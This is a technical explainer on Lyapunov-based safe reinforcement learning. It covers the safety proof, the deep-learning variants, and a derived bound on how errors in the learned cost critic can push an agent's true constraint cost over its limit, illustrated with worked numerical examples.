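# Errors in the learned cost value function of Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning

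## What does the Lyapunov method for constrained decision processes guarantee?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result and its cost, and changes its behaviour to reduce the total cost. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second total that must stay under a limit during and after training. For a robot, this second total might be the number of collisions or their combined force.

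*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory, to break a limit on the total cost of a run into separate conditions on what the agent does in each state. It proves that an agent meeting these conditions keeps to the limit on average. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to continuous actions, such as the velocity of a wheeled robot. The 2018 proof assumes the agent knows the exact cost of its current behaviour, but the versions for large problems use a neural network's estimate, which has errors. How much of the guarantee still holds despite these errors depends on where the proof uses the exact values, so this section describes the exact method first.

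### The decision problem and its limit

Both papers work with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step, the agent picks an action a in state x, and the environment moves to state x′ with probability P(x′|x,a). Each step has two costs. The agent tries to minimise the task cost c(x,a), for instance the time it takes to reach a goal. The constraint cost d(x), which lies between 0 and a maximum D_max, counts towards the constraint's limit. A policy π picks action a in state x with probability π(a|x).

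A discount factor γ, below 1, gives a cost t steps ahead the weight γ^t. This keeps totals finite: a cost of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1−γ). The cost value function of a policy is its expected discounted total of constraint costs from a given state,

D_π(x) = E( d(x_0) + γ·d(x_1) + γ²·d(x_2) + … ), starting at x and following π.

Every run begins in a start state x0. A policy is feasible if D_π(x0) ≤ d0, where d0 is a limit the designer sets. Solving the CMDP means finding the feasible policy with the lowest expected task cost.

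The 2018 paper uses no discount factor. A run ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, at a random time but after at most T̄ steps, and the length of the run replaces the 1/(1−γ) of the discounted setting.

The meaning of the limit d0 depends on the choice of d. If d is 1 in a hazardous region and 0 elsewhere, the undiscounted total is the expected number of steps spent there. If the designer adds one bit of memory to the state so that d is 1 only on the first entry, the total becomes the probability of ever entering the region, and d0 is then an acceptable probability of failure.

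The limit applies to expected cost, so single runs may exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) illustrate this in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* with a policy that has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. They also found this pattern in trained policies. On one simulated navigation task, constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm for CMDPs, had a mean cost of 19 against a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, accordingly rank a limit on expected cost below hard safety, which requires a condition to hold at every step.

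The limit also applies only from the start state. Gan and Mandal (2026) point out in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a policy can meet it and still behave unacceptably after some histories, because low costs early on or in other runs offset high ones later. They instead limit the expected cost that remains after every history the policy can reach, whereas the Lyapunov method aims to meet the ordinary, weaker limit. In an ordinary CMDP, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal. Under the stronger requirement, such policies are no longer sufficient for optimality, and even finding a nearly optimal policy of that kind is NP-hard.

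One more tool is necessary. The Bellman operator of a policy takes any guess V at the future cost and returns the cost of one step plus the discounted guess at the next state:

(T_π V)(x) = d(x) + γ · Σ_a π(a|x) · Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · V(x′).

The operator T_π preserves order, meaning that if V ≤ W at every state, then T_π V ≤ T_π W at every state. It also shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its size. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore makes every bounded guess converge to D_π, the only function it leaves unchanged.

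### From one limit to a condition at every state

The usual way to handle the limit is the Lagrangian method, which adds the weighted constraint cost to the task cost and tunes the weight until the limit holds. Chow and colleagues object that this makes a policy safe only once training has converged, so the agent may run unsafe policies during training. A cruder alternative spreads the limit evenly over time by capping the expected cost of each next step at d0/T̄. Every policy under that cap is feasible, but the cap also excludes many policies that meet the limit, because it prevents the agent from using more of the allowance at the steps where that would help most.

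The Lyapunov method lets an agent incur more cost at some steps than at others. In control theory, a Lyapunov function is zero at the state where a system should settle, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. Its existence shows that the system is stable. A CMDP need not settle at any state, so the function is used to limit cost instead. L(x) is the expected cost that the method allows from state x onwards, and the cost of the current step plus the expected discounted value of L at the next state must not exceed L(x).

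To build L, start from a baseline policy π_B that is known to be feasible, in practice the policy of the previous iteration. Its unused allowance is d0 − D_πB(x0). An auxiliary cost ε̃(x) ≥ 0, an extra charge per step, shares this out over the states. The Lyapunov function is the baseline's cost value plus the auxiliary cost it accumulates,

L(x) = E( Σ_t γ^t · (d(x_t) + ε̃(x_t)) ), starting at x and following π_B,

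with ε̃ small enough that L(x0) ≤ d0. The corresponding function of a state and a first action is Q_L(x,a) = d(x) + ε̃(x) + γ · Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′). A new policy π satisfies the Lyapunov constraint if, at every state x,

Σ_a (π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)) · Q_L(x,a) ≤ ε̃(x).

Changing the baseline's choice at x may raise the expected Q_L by at most the auxiliary cost at x. This condition is linear in the action probabilities, so with a finite number of actions the agent can find the best permitted choice at each state by solving a small linear program.

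Why does this make π feasible? Averaging Q_L over the baseline's actions gives back L(x), since L is by construction the baseline's own total. Averaging it over the new policy's actions gives (T_π L)(x) + ε̃(x). The constraint therefore says that (T_π L)(x) + ε̃(x) − L(x) ≤ ε̃(x), and the auxiliary cost cancels:

T_π L ≤ L at every state.

Because T_π preserves order, applying it to both sides of T_π L ≤ L gives T_π T_π L ≤ T_π L ≤ L, and k applications give (T_π)^k L ≤ L. As k grows, the left side converges to D_π. Hence D_π(x) ≤ L(x) at every state, and at the start state D_π(x0) ≤ L(x0) ≤ d0, which completes the safety proof.

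The size of the auxiliary cost remains open. A constant ε̃, charged at every step, adds ε̃/(1−γ) to the baseline's cost value, so L(x0) = D_πB(x0) + ε̃/(1−γ). Setting this equal to d0 uses up the allowance exactly:

ε̃ = (1−γ) · (d0 − D_πB(x0)).

In the 2018 setting, the agent instead divides the unused allowance by the expected length of a run, or by the maximum length T̄ where the expected length is hard to compute, which is more cautious. A constant ε̃ also simplifies the Lyapunov constraint, because it raises Q_L by the same amount for every state and action. That amount cancels in the difference between two policies, so the constraint involves only Q_D(x,a) = d(x) + γ · Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · D_πB(x′), the baseline's cost value after a first action a.

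Keeping ε̃ constant across states is a restriction. Chow and colleagues first define ε̃ as the auxiliary cost with the largest sum over all states that still keeps L(x0) within d0, reasoning that a larger ε̃ admits more policies. The resulting ε̃ puts the entire allowance on the state that the baseline visits least. The example below shows that this can be a poor place for it. The learning algorithms in both papers use the constant instead.

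### A two-state example

In an example with γ = 0.9 and a limit of 1, the agent starts in state s, where the constraint cost is 0. It can play "safe", which keeps it at s, or "fast", which takes it to state h, where the constraint cost is 1. From h it always returns to s. The task favours "fast", so the agent will play it as often as the constraint allows. Always playing "fast" would exceed the limit, with an expected cost of 4.74.

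The baseline always chooses the action safe. Its cost value is 0 at s and 1 at h, since a visit to h incurs a cost of 1 and no further cost follows. The baseline uses none of the limit, so ε̃ = 0.1 · (1 − 0) = 0.1. The cost values after a first action are Q_D(s, safe) = 0 and Q_D(s, fast) = 0.9 · 1 = 0.9. If the new policy chooses fast with probability p, the Lyapunov constraint at s is 0.9·p ≤ 0.1, so p can be at most 1/9.

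The true cost of the new policy follows from its own Bellman equations, D(s) = 0.9 · ((1−p)·D(s) + p·D(h)) and D(h) = 1 + 0.9·D(s), which give

D(s) = 0.9·p / (0.1 + 0.09·p).

At p = 1/9 the true cost is 0.91, so the policy is feasible and falls 0.09 below the limit. This gap comes from state h, where the constraint reserves 0.1 for each visit but the agent has no choice of action and so cannot use it. The policy makes 0.91 discounted visits to h, which leaves 0.091 unused, exactly the gap between the true cost and the limit.

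The auxiliary cost with the largest sum would fail altogether here. The baseline never visits h, so the auxiliary cost at h adds nothing to L(s) and could grow without bound. Increasing it would not help, because the only decision is at s.

The example also shows both weaknesses of the limit. With probability 1/81, the new policy plays fast at its first two opportunities, and by then the run has accumulated a cost of 0.9 + 0.729 ≈ 1.63. The expected cost from h is 1.82, well above 1. The proof bounds this expected cost by L(h) = 2, not by d0.

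### Safe policy iteration

Chow and colleagues' safe policy iteration repeats this update. It starts from a feasible policy, such as the one with the lowest constraint cost, which is feasible if any policy is. In each round, the agent takes its current policy as the baseline and computes the baseline's expected task cost and cost value function. It then uses the cost value function to compute the auxiliary cost and L. At every state, it chooses the action probabilities that satisfy the Lyapunov constraint and minimise the expected task cost, assuming the baseline takes over from the next step. The resulting policy becomes the baseline for the next round.

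"Consistent feasibility" means that if one policy in the sequence is feasible, the next is too. The proof above gives most of the argument. The remaining step is to show that at least one policy always satisfies the update's constraint. The baseline does, because the left side is then 0 and ε̃ is not negative. By induction, if the first policy is feasible, so is every later one, including the intermediate policies that a learning agent would have to execute. The expected task cost also never rises from one round to the next, since the update can always keep the baseline.

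In the two-state example the rounds run as follows.

| Baseline's probability of "fast" | Baseline's true cost from s | Auxiliary cost ε̃ | Probability of "fast" after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1111 |
| 0.1111 | 0.9091 | 0.0091 | 0.1222 |
| 0.1222 | 0.9910 | 0.0009 | 0.1233 |

The probabilities approach 10/81, or about 0.1235, where the true cost is exactly 1. The auxiliary cost shrinks as the baseline's cost nears the limit, so the steps become shorter and the cost never exceeds the limit.

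Chow and colleagues tested the procedure with full knowledge of the transition probabilities on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent has at most 200 steps to reach a goal and incurs a constraint cost of 1 each time it is on an obstacle, with a limit of 5. Safe policy iteration stayed feasible and performed well at every obstacle density, from none to half the grid. The more cautious methods, including the one with a cap on each step, were also feasible but hardly improved on their starting policy, and the Lagrangian method began to break the limit as the obstacles grew denser. The proof already implied that safe policy iteration would keep to the limit, but the experiment also showed that it gave up little performance to do so.

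### Safety does not depend on being near the optimum

The guarantees so far do not establish that the procedure finds the best feasible policy. The 2018 paper addresses that in a separate theorem, which requires a different kind of condition.

The reasoning starts from the optimal policy. For any baseline there is some auxiliary cost, possibly negative at some states, that turns L into the cost value function of the optimal policy. Nobody can compute it without knowing that policy, but its size is at most 2·T̄·D_max times the total variation distance between the optimal policy and the baseline at the state in question. (The total variation distance is the share of decisions one would have to change to turn one policy into the other.) Chow and colleagues use this upper bound as the auxiliary cost and ask when the resulting L still respects the limit and also admits the optimal policy. Their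 answer is Assumption 1, which requires the baseline to be close to the optimal policy. It implies, at every state,

total variation distance ≤ (d0 − D_πB(x0)) / (2·T̄²·D_max).

The horizon is squared because a changed action can affect the cost of every remaining step, and such changes can occur at every step. The grid experiment has a horizon of 200, a limit of 5 and unit costs. With the most favourable baseline, which incurs no cost, the right side is 5/80,000, or about 0.00006. The optimal policy may then differ from the baseline in one decision out of 16,000, or one in 80 full-length runs. A route around the obstacles and a shortcut through them differ by far more than that at the point where they separate. The second part of Assumption 1 can be even stricter, since the permitted distance is zero if, from some state, some policy would incur the maximum cost at every step until the time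 limit.

So the optimality theorem covers only baselines that are already nearly optimal, and the paper acknowledges that the assumption is hard to check because the optimal policy is unknown. It also says that safe policy iteration has no guarantee of optimality but often comes close in practice. The safety proof does not depend on the optimal policy, so it still holds when Assumption 1 fails. In the two-state example, the discounted form of the assumption allows a distance of at most 0.005 between the baseline and the optimal policy. The actual distance for the first baseline is 0.123, yet every policy in the table is feasible.

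### What the safety proof does depend on

The proof requires a feasible baseline. If the baseline is infeasible, d0 − D_πB(x0) is negative and so is ε̃. The baseline then fails its own constraint, so the induction has no base case.

It needs the exact value of D_πB(x0), which fixes ε̃. Only then does L(x0) come out at d0 and not somewhere above it.

The guarantee also requires the exact Q_L for every action the new policy might take. The step from the Lyapunov constraint to T_π L ≤ L works because L equals its one-step backup, which is the immediate cost plus the discounted L at the next state. If an estimate of L differs from its backup, the difference remains as an error term in this step. The actions that matter most are often those the baseline avoids. In the example, the result depends on Q_D(s, fast) = 0.9, but the baseline never plays fast and never reaches h. An agent with a complete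 model of the environment can calculate this value, but one that learns from experience has to get it from other data or from a network's extrapolation.

Finally, the constraint has to hold at every state the new policy reaches, not just on average over states. This includes states the baseline never visited.

The grid experiment with known transitions met all of these requirements. The deep learning versions meet them only approximately, as Chow and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 when they wrote that their algorithms maintain safety throughout training "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation". Kushwaha and Biron still list the validity of Lyapunov conditions under function approximation as an open problem in the field.

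## Which learned quantities replace the exact ones in the deep versions?

The deep algorithms impose the Lyapunov constraint of safe policy iteration but use neural networks to estimate its terms. The main network is the cost critic Q̂(x,a), which estimates the baseline's expected total constraint cost after action a in state x. Its average over the baseline's actions, V̂(x), replaces the exact cost value D_πB(x). Chow and colleagues proposed two such algorithms in 2018 for problems with a finite number of actions, and four more in 2019 for continuous actions.

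### Safe DQN and safe DPI

Safe DQN builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learns a value for each action and prefers the best one. Safe DPI is an approximate form of safe policy iteration. In Chow and colleagues' pseudo-code for both, the agent acts with its current policy π_k, which is also the baseline. For every step, it stores the state x, the action a, both costs and the next state x′ in a replay buffer. It trains its networks on batches from this buffer, so a batch can mix steps from many earlier policies.

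The training method is temporal-difference learning. It moves the estimate for (x,a) towards a target, which consists of the observed cost of one step plus the network's own estimate at x′. For the cost critic, the target in both algorithms is

y_D = d(x) + Σ_a′ π_k(a′|x′) · Q̂(x′,a′),

without a discount factor, as everywhere in the 2018 setting. The agent trains two more networks in the same way.

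| Network | What it estimates | Next action in the target, safe DQN | Next action in the target, safe DPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost critic | Remaining constraint cost | Average over the current policy π_k | Average over π_k |
| Stopping-time network | Remaining number of steps | Average over π_k | Average over π_k |
| Task critic | Remaining task cost | Average over the improved policy that solves the linear program at x′ | Average over π_k |

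So the cost critic's target averages over all the actions π_k might take at x′, rather than using the action the agent actually took there or the one that looks best. Old steps remain usable because the environment's response to action a does not depend on which policy chose a, and the rest of the target uses π_k. Old data does still affect which states and actions the critic estimates well.

The pseudo-code differs from the experiments. The pseudo-code prioritises steps with large temporal-difference errors, but in the experiments the agent sampled steps uniformly from the buffer. For safe DPI, the printed loss uses the same network parameters in the estimate and the target, so minimising it would also move the target. In the experiments, the agent used separate target networks, refreshed every 10 iterations. Each iteration was one episode of 100 steps and 10 training steps on batches of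 128. The baseline changed every 50 iterations, so the networks had 500 training steps to fit each new one.

The stopping-time network Q̂_T is necessary because the 2018 method divides the unused allowance by the expected length of a run. With T̂(x0) for the average of Q̂_T over the baseline's actions at x0, the learned auxiliary cost is

ε̃ = (d0 − V̂(x0)) / T̂(x0).

The network enters a second time in the Lyapunov function, Q̂_L = Q̂ + ε̃·Q̂_T. Unlike in the discounted setting, a constant auxiliary cost does not cancel here, because some actions lead to longer runs and so accumulate it more often. Written out, the Lyapunov constraint becomes

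Σ_a (π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)) · Q̂(x,a) ≤ ε̃ · (1 − Σ_a (π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)) · Q̂_T(x,a)).

If changing the policy at x lengthens the run by more than one step, the right side is negative and the new policy has to reduce the expected constraint cost. An error in Q̂_T can therefore loosen or tighten the constraint even where the cost critic is exact. Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline's cost is 3 and its runs last 40 steps on average. The correct ε̃ is 2/40 = 0.05. If the network predicts half the true length for every run, ε̃ doubles to 0.1. Over the true 40 steps this adds 4 to the baseline's cost of 3, so the Lyapunov function at x0 is 7, which exceeds the limit of 5.

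The agent uses these estimates to solve the exact method's small linear program at each sampled state. It then trains a policy network to imitate the solutions, which is called policy distillation.

### SDDPG and SPPO

When actions are continuous, the agent can no longer compare them one by one. The 2019 algorithms instead adjust the parameters θ of a policy network in the direction that lowers the expected task cost. SDDPG builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which can learn from a replay buffer. SPPO builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from runs of the current policy and penalises large changes to it.

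In each round, Chow and colleagues' agent collects several runs with the baseline, then fits a task critic and a cost critic. SDDPG trains the cost critic by minimising the mean squared Bellman residual, optionally with old steps from the buffer. In standard DDPG, the target uses the next action that the current deterministic policy would take at x′. SPPO uses generalized advantage estimation, which estimates how much more an action costs than the policy's average by taking a weighted sum of temporal-difference errors along a run. A tuning parameter sets the weight given to observed costs relative to the critic's predictions.

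These algorithms use a discount factor and need no stopping-time network. The auxiliary cost is

ε̃ = (1−γ) · (d0 − V̂(x0)).

Each base algorithm comes in two versions, which differ in how they enforce the constraint.

Parameter projection restricts the change in θ. It replaces the left side of the Lyapunov constraint with a linear approximation around the baseline's parameters θ_B and then averages over M sampled states:

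(θ − θ_B) · (1/M) Σ_i ∇_θ E_{a∼π_θ}[Q̂(x_i,a)] ≤ ε̃.

If we divide this by 1−γ and substitute ε̃, it requires the baseline's estimated cost plus the predicted change to stay below d0. Chow and colleagues point out that CPO uses the same constraint, so CPO without its line search is a special case of their method. The state-by-state constraint has become a single constraint on an average. To enforce it, the agent computes a weight λ* from the gradients of both critics, adds λ* times the cost critic to the task critic, and updates the policy network on the sum.

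Action projection restricts the action itself. The policy network proposes an action π_θ(x), and an extra layer, the safety layer, moves it as little as possible until it satisfies a linear version of the constraint at x. The layer needs only the action gradient g(x), which is the slope of the cost critic with respect to the action, at the baseline's action. Chow, Nachum and colleagues, in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, the version of the work published in 2020, optionally mix the proposal with the baseline's action first. Without this mixing, their solution is

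a = π_θ(x) − λ*·g(x), with λ* = max(0, g(x)·(π_θ(x) − π_B(x)) − ε̃) / (g(x)·g(x)).

(The 2019 text prints a plus sign before λ*, which would push the action the wrong way.)

For example, suppose the action is a speed, with a baseline of 1.0 and a proposal of 1.4. The expected cost has a slope of 0.5 in the speed, and the allowed rise ε̃ is 0.02. The proposal would raise the expected cost by 0.2, so the layer cuts the speed to 1.04, where the rise is 0.02. If the cost critic's slope were 0.05 instead of the correct 0.5, the predicted rise at 1.4 would be 0.02, and the layer would leave the speed at 1.4.

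### The two places where the cost critic enters

In all of these algorithms, the cost critic affects both sides of the constraint. Its value at x0 sets the auxiliary cost, which is the right side. On the left side, the differences in its values between actions, or its action gradient, determine which policies satisfy the constraint. The same critic error can have very different effects on the two sides.

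With γ = 0.99, a cost limit of 10 and a baseline whose true cost is 8, the unused allowance is 2, so ε̃ = 0.01 · 2 = 0.02 at each state. A cost critic with a 1% error, which would be a good fit by most standards, is off by 0.08, or four times ε̃.

The factor 1−γ shrinks this error at x0. If V̂(x0) is 7.92 instead of 8, ε̃ rises by 4%, from 0.02 to 0.0208. But the extra 0.0008 applies at every step, so it adds up to the full 0.08 over a whole run.

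On the left side, a critic error cancels if it is the same for every action in a state, but counts in full if it affects only one action. Suppose that in some state an alternative action's true expected cost is 0.10 higher than that of the baseline's action, and the allowed increase is 0.02. The agent may switch to the alternative with probability 0.2, since 0.2 · 0.10 = 0.02. If the critic underestimates the alternative's cost by 0.08, the difference appears to be 0.02, and the agent may switch completely. The expected cost from that state rises by 0.10 instead of 0.02. The next section covers how such errors add up over a run.

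The error becomes larger relative to the auxiliary cost as training goes on, because the auxiliary cost shrinks as the baseline nears the limit. At a baseline cost of 9.9, ε̃ is 0.001, while a 1% error is still about 0.1. A longer horizon also shrinks ε̃. With γ = 0.999 and the original baseline cost of 8, it is 0.002.

Smaller policy changes reduce the problem but slow improvement. In 2018, Chow and colleagues suggested that the agent could make learning more stable by moving only a fraction α of the way from π_k to the new policy. With α = 0.1, the mistaken switch in the example would raise the cost by 0.01, which is within the allowance.

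Action projection also relies on the cost critic's slope with respect to the action, which can be wrong even when the critic's values are accurate. An error of 0.01·sin(100a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1, twice the true slope in the speed example. Training on the Bellman residual directly penalises only errors in the values.

### Why the algorithms use a constant auxiliary cost

Chow and colleagues' first definition of ε̃, as the auxiliary cost with the largest sum, would be far more sensitive to estimation error. Two later papers, *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) and *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021), also describe the method in terms of the largest auxiliary cost. In the discounted setting this definition is the linear program

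maximise Σ_x ε(x), subject to Σ_x n(x)·ε(x) ≤ d0 − D_πB(x0) and ε(x) ≥ 0,

where n(x) is the expected discounted number of visits that the baseline makes to x.

Each unit of auxiliary cost adds 1 to the program's objective in any state x, but uses n(x) of the allowance. The objective is therefore largest when the whole allowance goes to the least-visited state, where n(x) is smallest. The auxiliary cost there equals the allowance divided by n(x).

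If the allowance is 2 and the agent estimates that the baseline visits a state 0.001 times per run, ε̃ is 2,000 at that state. If the true visit count is 0.004, ε̃ adds 8 to the Lyapunov function at x0 instead of 2. With a baseline cost of 8, the function's value there is 16, above the limit of 10. Such an underestimate is likely because the program picks the smallest estimated count among many rarely visited states, so it tends to select states that the sample happened to miss. If a state does not appear in the data at all, its estimated count is 0 and the solution is infinite. At every state other than the selected one, the constraint has no slack, so even a tiny error in Q̂_L can allow a policy change that the constraint should exclude.

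The constant auxiliary cost depends on V̂(x0) and, in the 2018 algorithms, on T̂(x0). It does not require visit counts for individual states. Since every run starts at x0, the agent has more data about this state than about most others.

### What a perfect cost critic would leave unsolved

Three other approximations would remain even if the cost critic were exact.

Policy distillation trains the policy network to be close to the permitted solution, without distinguishing errors that raise the cost from errors that lower it. In the two-state example, the constraint allows "fast" with probability 1/9. Distillation measures closeness by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is less than 0.002 for a network that outputs 0.15. But that network's true cost is 1.19, above the limit of 1.

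Parameter projection averages the constraint over sampled states, so a fall in expected cost at some states can offset a rise at others, whereas the safety proof requires the constraint to hold at every state. The average also weights states by how often the baseline policy visits them, and the new policy may visit different ones. Action projection avoids this averaging by correcting the action at each state the agent encounters.

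Both projections rely on a first-order expansion, which treats the cost as linear near the baseline. If the cost grows with the square of the distance from the baseline's action, its slope there is 0 and every action satisfies the linear constraint. Chow and colleagues assume that the higher-order terms the expansion drops are small because both methods also penalise moving far from the baseline.

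Chow and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations weaken the safety guarantee. In 2018 they claimed that safe DPI keeps properties such as safety during training, "assuming the function approximations (for both value and policy) have low errors". In 2019 they warned that the algorithm "may take a bad step" to an infeasible policy, and proposed a safeguard update for recovering from it and a stricter limit, d0·(1−δ), to leave room for error. They were most explicit in the 2020 version, where they wrote that their algorithms do not account for function approximation error and therefore have "no provable safety guarantee". They also revised the abstract's description of an agent that acts only through "safe policies", changing the phrase to "near-safe policies". None of these statements specifies how low the errors must be.

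## How far can errors in the cost critic push the true cost over the limit?

An agent cannot measure the critic error directly, because it does not know the true cost value of its baseline. It can check whether the cost critic's estimates agree with each other from one step to the next. The Bellman residual measures this:

r(x,a) = d(x) + γ · Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · V̂(x′) − Q̂(x,a).

The residual is positive where the critic's estimate for an action is lower than the cost of one step plus the critic's estimate of the cost that follows. An exact critic has a residual of 0 everywhere.

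Suppose the agent uses the same critic for both sides of the Lyapunov constraint, and the new policy π satisfies this learned constraint at every state it visits. Then

D_π(x0) ≤ d0 + (1/(1−γ)) · (average of r under the occupancy of π).

The occupancy of π is the distribution of the states and actions that π visits from x0, with step t weighted by (1−γ)·γ^t. Dividing the average residual under this distribution by 1−γ gives the discounted sum of residuals over the run. With γ = 0.99, an average residual of 0.01 allows the true cost to exceed the limit by up to 1.

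Chow and colleagues do not state this bound in their 2018 or 2019 papers, and it is not a theorem from the literature. The derivation below applies a standard identity to their constraint.

### Deriving the bound

Take a run of the new policy through the states x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on. In the sum

Σ_t γ^t · (γ·V̂(x_{t+1}) − V̂(x_t)),

every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum therefore collapses, or telescopes, to −V̂(x0). Adding the discounted constraint costs of the run and taking the expectation gives

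D_π(x0) − V̂(x0) = E( Σ_t γ^t · (d(x_t) + γ·V̂(x_{t+1}) − V̂(x_t)) ), following π.

By the definition of the residual, the expected value of d(x_t) + γ·V̂(x_{t+1}) after action a_t is Q̂(x_t,a_t) + r(x_t,a_t). Hence

D_π(x0) = V̂(x0) + E( Σ_t γ^t · (Q̂(x_t,a_t) − V̂(x_t)) ) + E( Σ_t γ^t · r(x_t,a_t) ).

The middle term is the discounted sum, along the run, of the left side of the learned Lyapunov constraint. The constraint caps the left side at ε̃ per step, so the sum is at most ε̃/(1−γ), which equals d0 − V̂(x0) because ε̃ = (1−γ)·(d0 − V̂(x0)). The two V̂(x0) terms cancel, which leaves a bound of d0 plus the discounted sum of residuals. If the new policy leaves part of ε̃ unused at some steps, its true cost is below this bound by exactly the discounted sum of the unused parts.

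Two examples from the previous section show that errors of the same size can lead to very different excesses over the limit. Both have γ = 0.99, a limit of 10 and a baseline cost of 8. If the critic is too low by 0.08 for every state and action, the residual at each step is 0.08 − 0.99·0.08 = 0.0008, and the true cost of a whole run exceeds the limit by at most 0.08. If the critic is exact except that it underestimates one alternative action by 0.08 in every state, the residual of that action is 0.08, and an agent that switches to it everywhere can exceed the limit by 8. Each switch adds 0.10 to the true cost, and the discount factors sum to 100, so the cost rises from 8 to 18.

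### The identity behind it

With an exact critic, the residual term disappears and the identity becomes the performance-difference lemma. This lemma writes the difference in cost between two policies as a sum over the steps of one policy's path. Each term is the extra cost of taking that policy's action and following the other policy afterwards. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the discounted form with the same telescoping proof and cites Kakade and Langford (2002), while *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard (1960).

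The telescoping works for any bounded function, including the output of a badly trained network. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states this explicitly for its decomposition into Bellman residuals. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) has a similar result for approximate value functions, which it calls the extended value difference lemma or simulation lemma. Similarly, *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) generalises the performance-difference lemma to an arbitrary function of state and action.

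The closest match is a lemma in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020), a paper on learning from a fixed dataset. Xie and Jiang show that, for any function Q and any policy, the error in the policy's estimated return equals the discounted sum of residuals under the policy's own occupancy. Their residual averages Q at the next state over that policy's actions, whereas the residual above averages over the baseline's actions, because the cost critic estimates the baseline's cost. This difference produces the middle term, which the Lyapunov constraint bounds.

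### The two-state example with a wrong critic

In the two-state example, γ is 0.9, the limit is 1, and the baseline always avoids the costly state h. The correct value of Q_D(s, fast) is 0.9, but suppose the critic estimates 0.3 and its other estimates are correct. The baseline's estimated cost is still 0, so ε̃ is still 0.1. The learned constraint becomes 0.3·p ≤ 0.1, so the agent plays fast with probability p = 1/3 instead of 1/9. The true cost is then 0.9·(1/3) / (0.1 + 0.09·(1/3)) ≈ 2.31, more than twice the limit.

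The residual is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for fast and 0 elsewhere. The new policy makes 7.69 discounted visits to s and plays fast on a third of them, or 2.56 times. The residuals add up to 2.56 · 0.6 = 1.54, so the bound is 1 + 1.54 = 2.54. The remaining gap of 0.23 is the unused allowance at h, which is 0.1 for each of the 2.31 discounted visits there.

Other estimates for fast give these results:

| Estimate of Q_D(s, fast) | Residual of fast | Probability of fast after the update | True cost | Bound |
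|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.056 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0 | 0.111 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 2.31 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 4.74 | 5.21 |

An underestimate makes the agent unsafe, while an overestimate makes it more cautious than necessary. The harm grows faster than the error. Lowering the estimate from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the residual by only a third but triples the probability of the fast action and doubles the true cost.

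The agent can misjudge an action because of a residual elsewhere. Suppose the critic estimates the cost value of h as 1/3 instead of 1. An estimate of 0.3 for fast then equals its backup, 0.9 · 1/3, so its residual is 0. The residual is instead at h, where it is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The new policy makes 2.31 discounted visits to h, so the sum is again 1.54 and the bound is again 2.54.

### Which errors count

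Only positive residuals can push the bound above d0, and negative ones elsewhere on the path can offset them. Xie and Jiang stress that an analysis loses this cancellation once it takes absolute values, as analyses of algorithms that minimise squared errors usually do. But an agent cannot rely on cancellation in advance, because it depends on how often the new policy visits each state and action, so a cautious estimate sets the negative residuals to 0.

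The weights come from the new policy's occupancy, not the baseline's. Since the baseline in the example never plays fast, a critic trained only on the baseline's steps could have a training loss of 0 and still allow a true cost of 4.74. Residuals on the training data measure how well the critic fits that data, which may come from quite different states and actions than the new policy visits.

The derivation does not assume that the baseline is feasible, use the baseline's true cost, or require ε̃ to be positive. If the baseline's true cost is 15, the limit is 10 and the critic is exact, any policy that satisfies the constraint has a cost of at most 10. Finding such a policy is difficult, because ε̃ is negative and the policy has to lower the expected cost at every state it visits.

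However, V̂(x0) cancels only if the agent takes both sides of the constraint from the same critic. If the agent estimated the baseline's cost separately, for instance by averaging the observed costs of complete runs, the bound would contain an extra term, V̂(x0) minus the separate estimate. This term is negative and tightens the bound when the critic underestimates the cost from x0 and the separate estimate is accurate.

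### Errors do not add up over iterations

The residual bound does not grow from round to round, even though each new policy becomes the next baseline, because it compares every new policy with d0. If the new policy satisfies the current learned constraint, the excess over d0 is at most the discounted sum of the current critic's residuals, whatever happened in earlier rounds. By contrast, a guarantee of the form "at most 0.5 worse than the baseline" would allow an excess of 5 after ten rounds.

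The two-state example shows this if the agent refits the critic to each new baseline but every fit has the same residual, 0.6 for fast and 0 elsewhere.

| Round | Critic's estimate of the baseline's cost | Probability of fast after the update | True cost | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 2.31 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.433 | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.463 | 2.94 | 2.96 |

The true cost rises at first because the agent plays fast more often and so encounters the same residual more often. It levels off at 3 as the critic's estimate approaches the limit of 1, so the true cost never exceeds the limit by more than 2, however many rounds follow.

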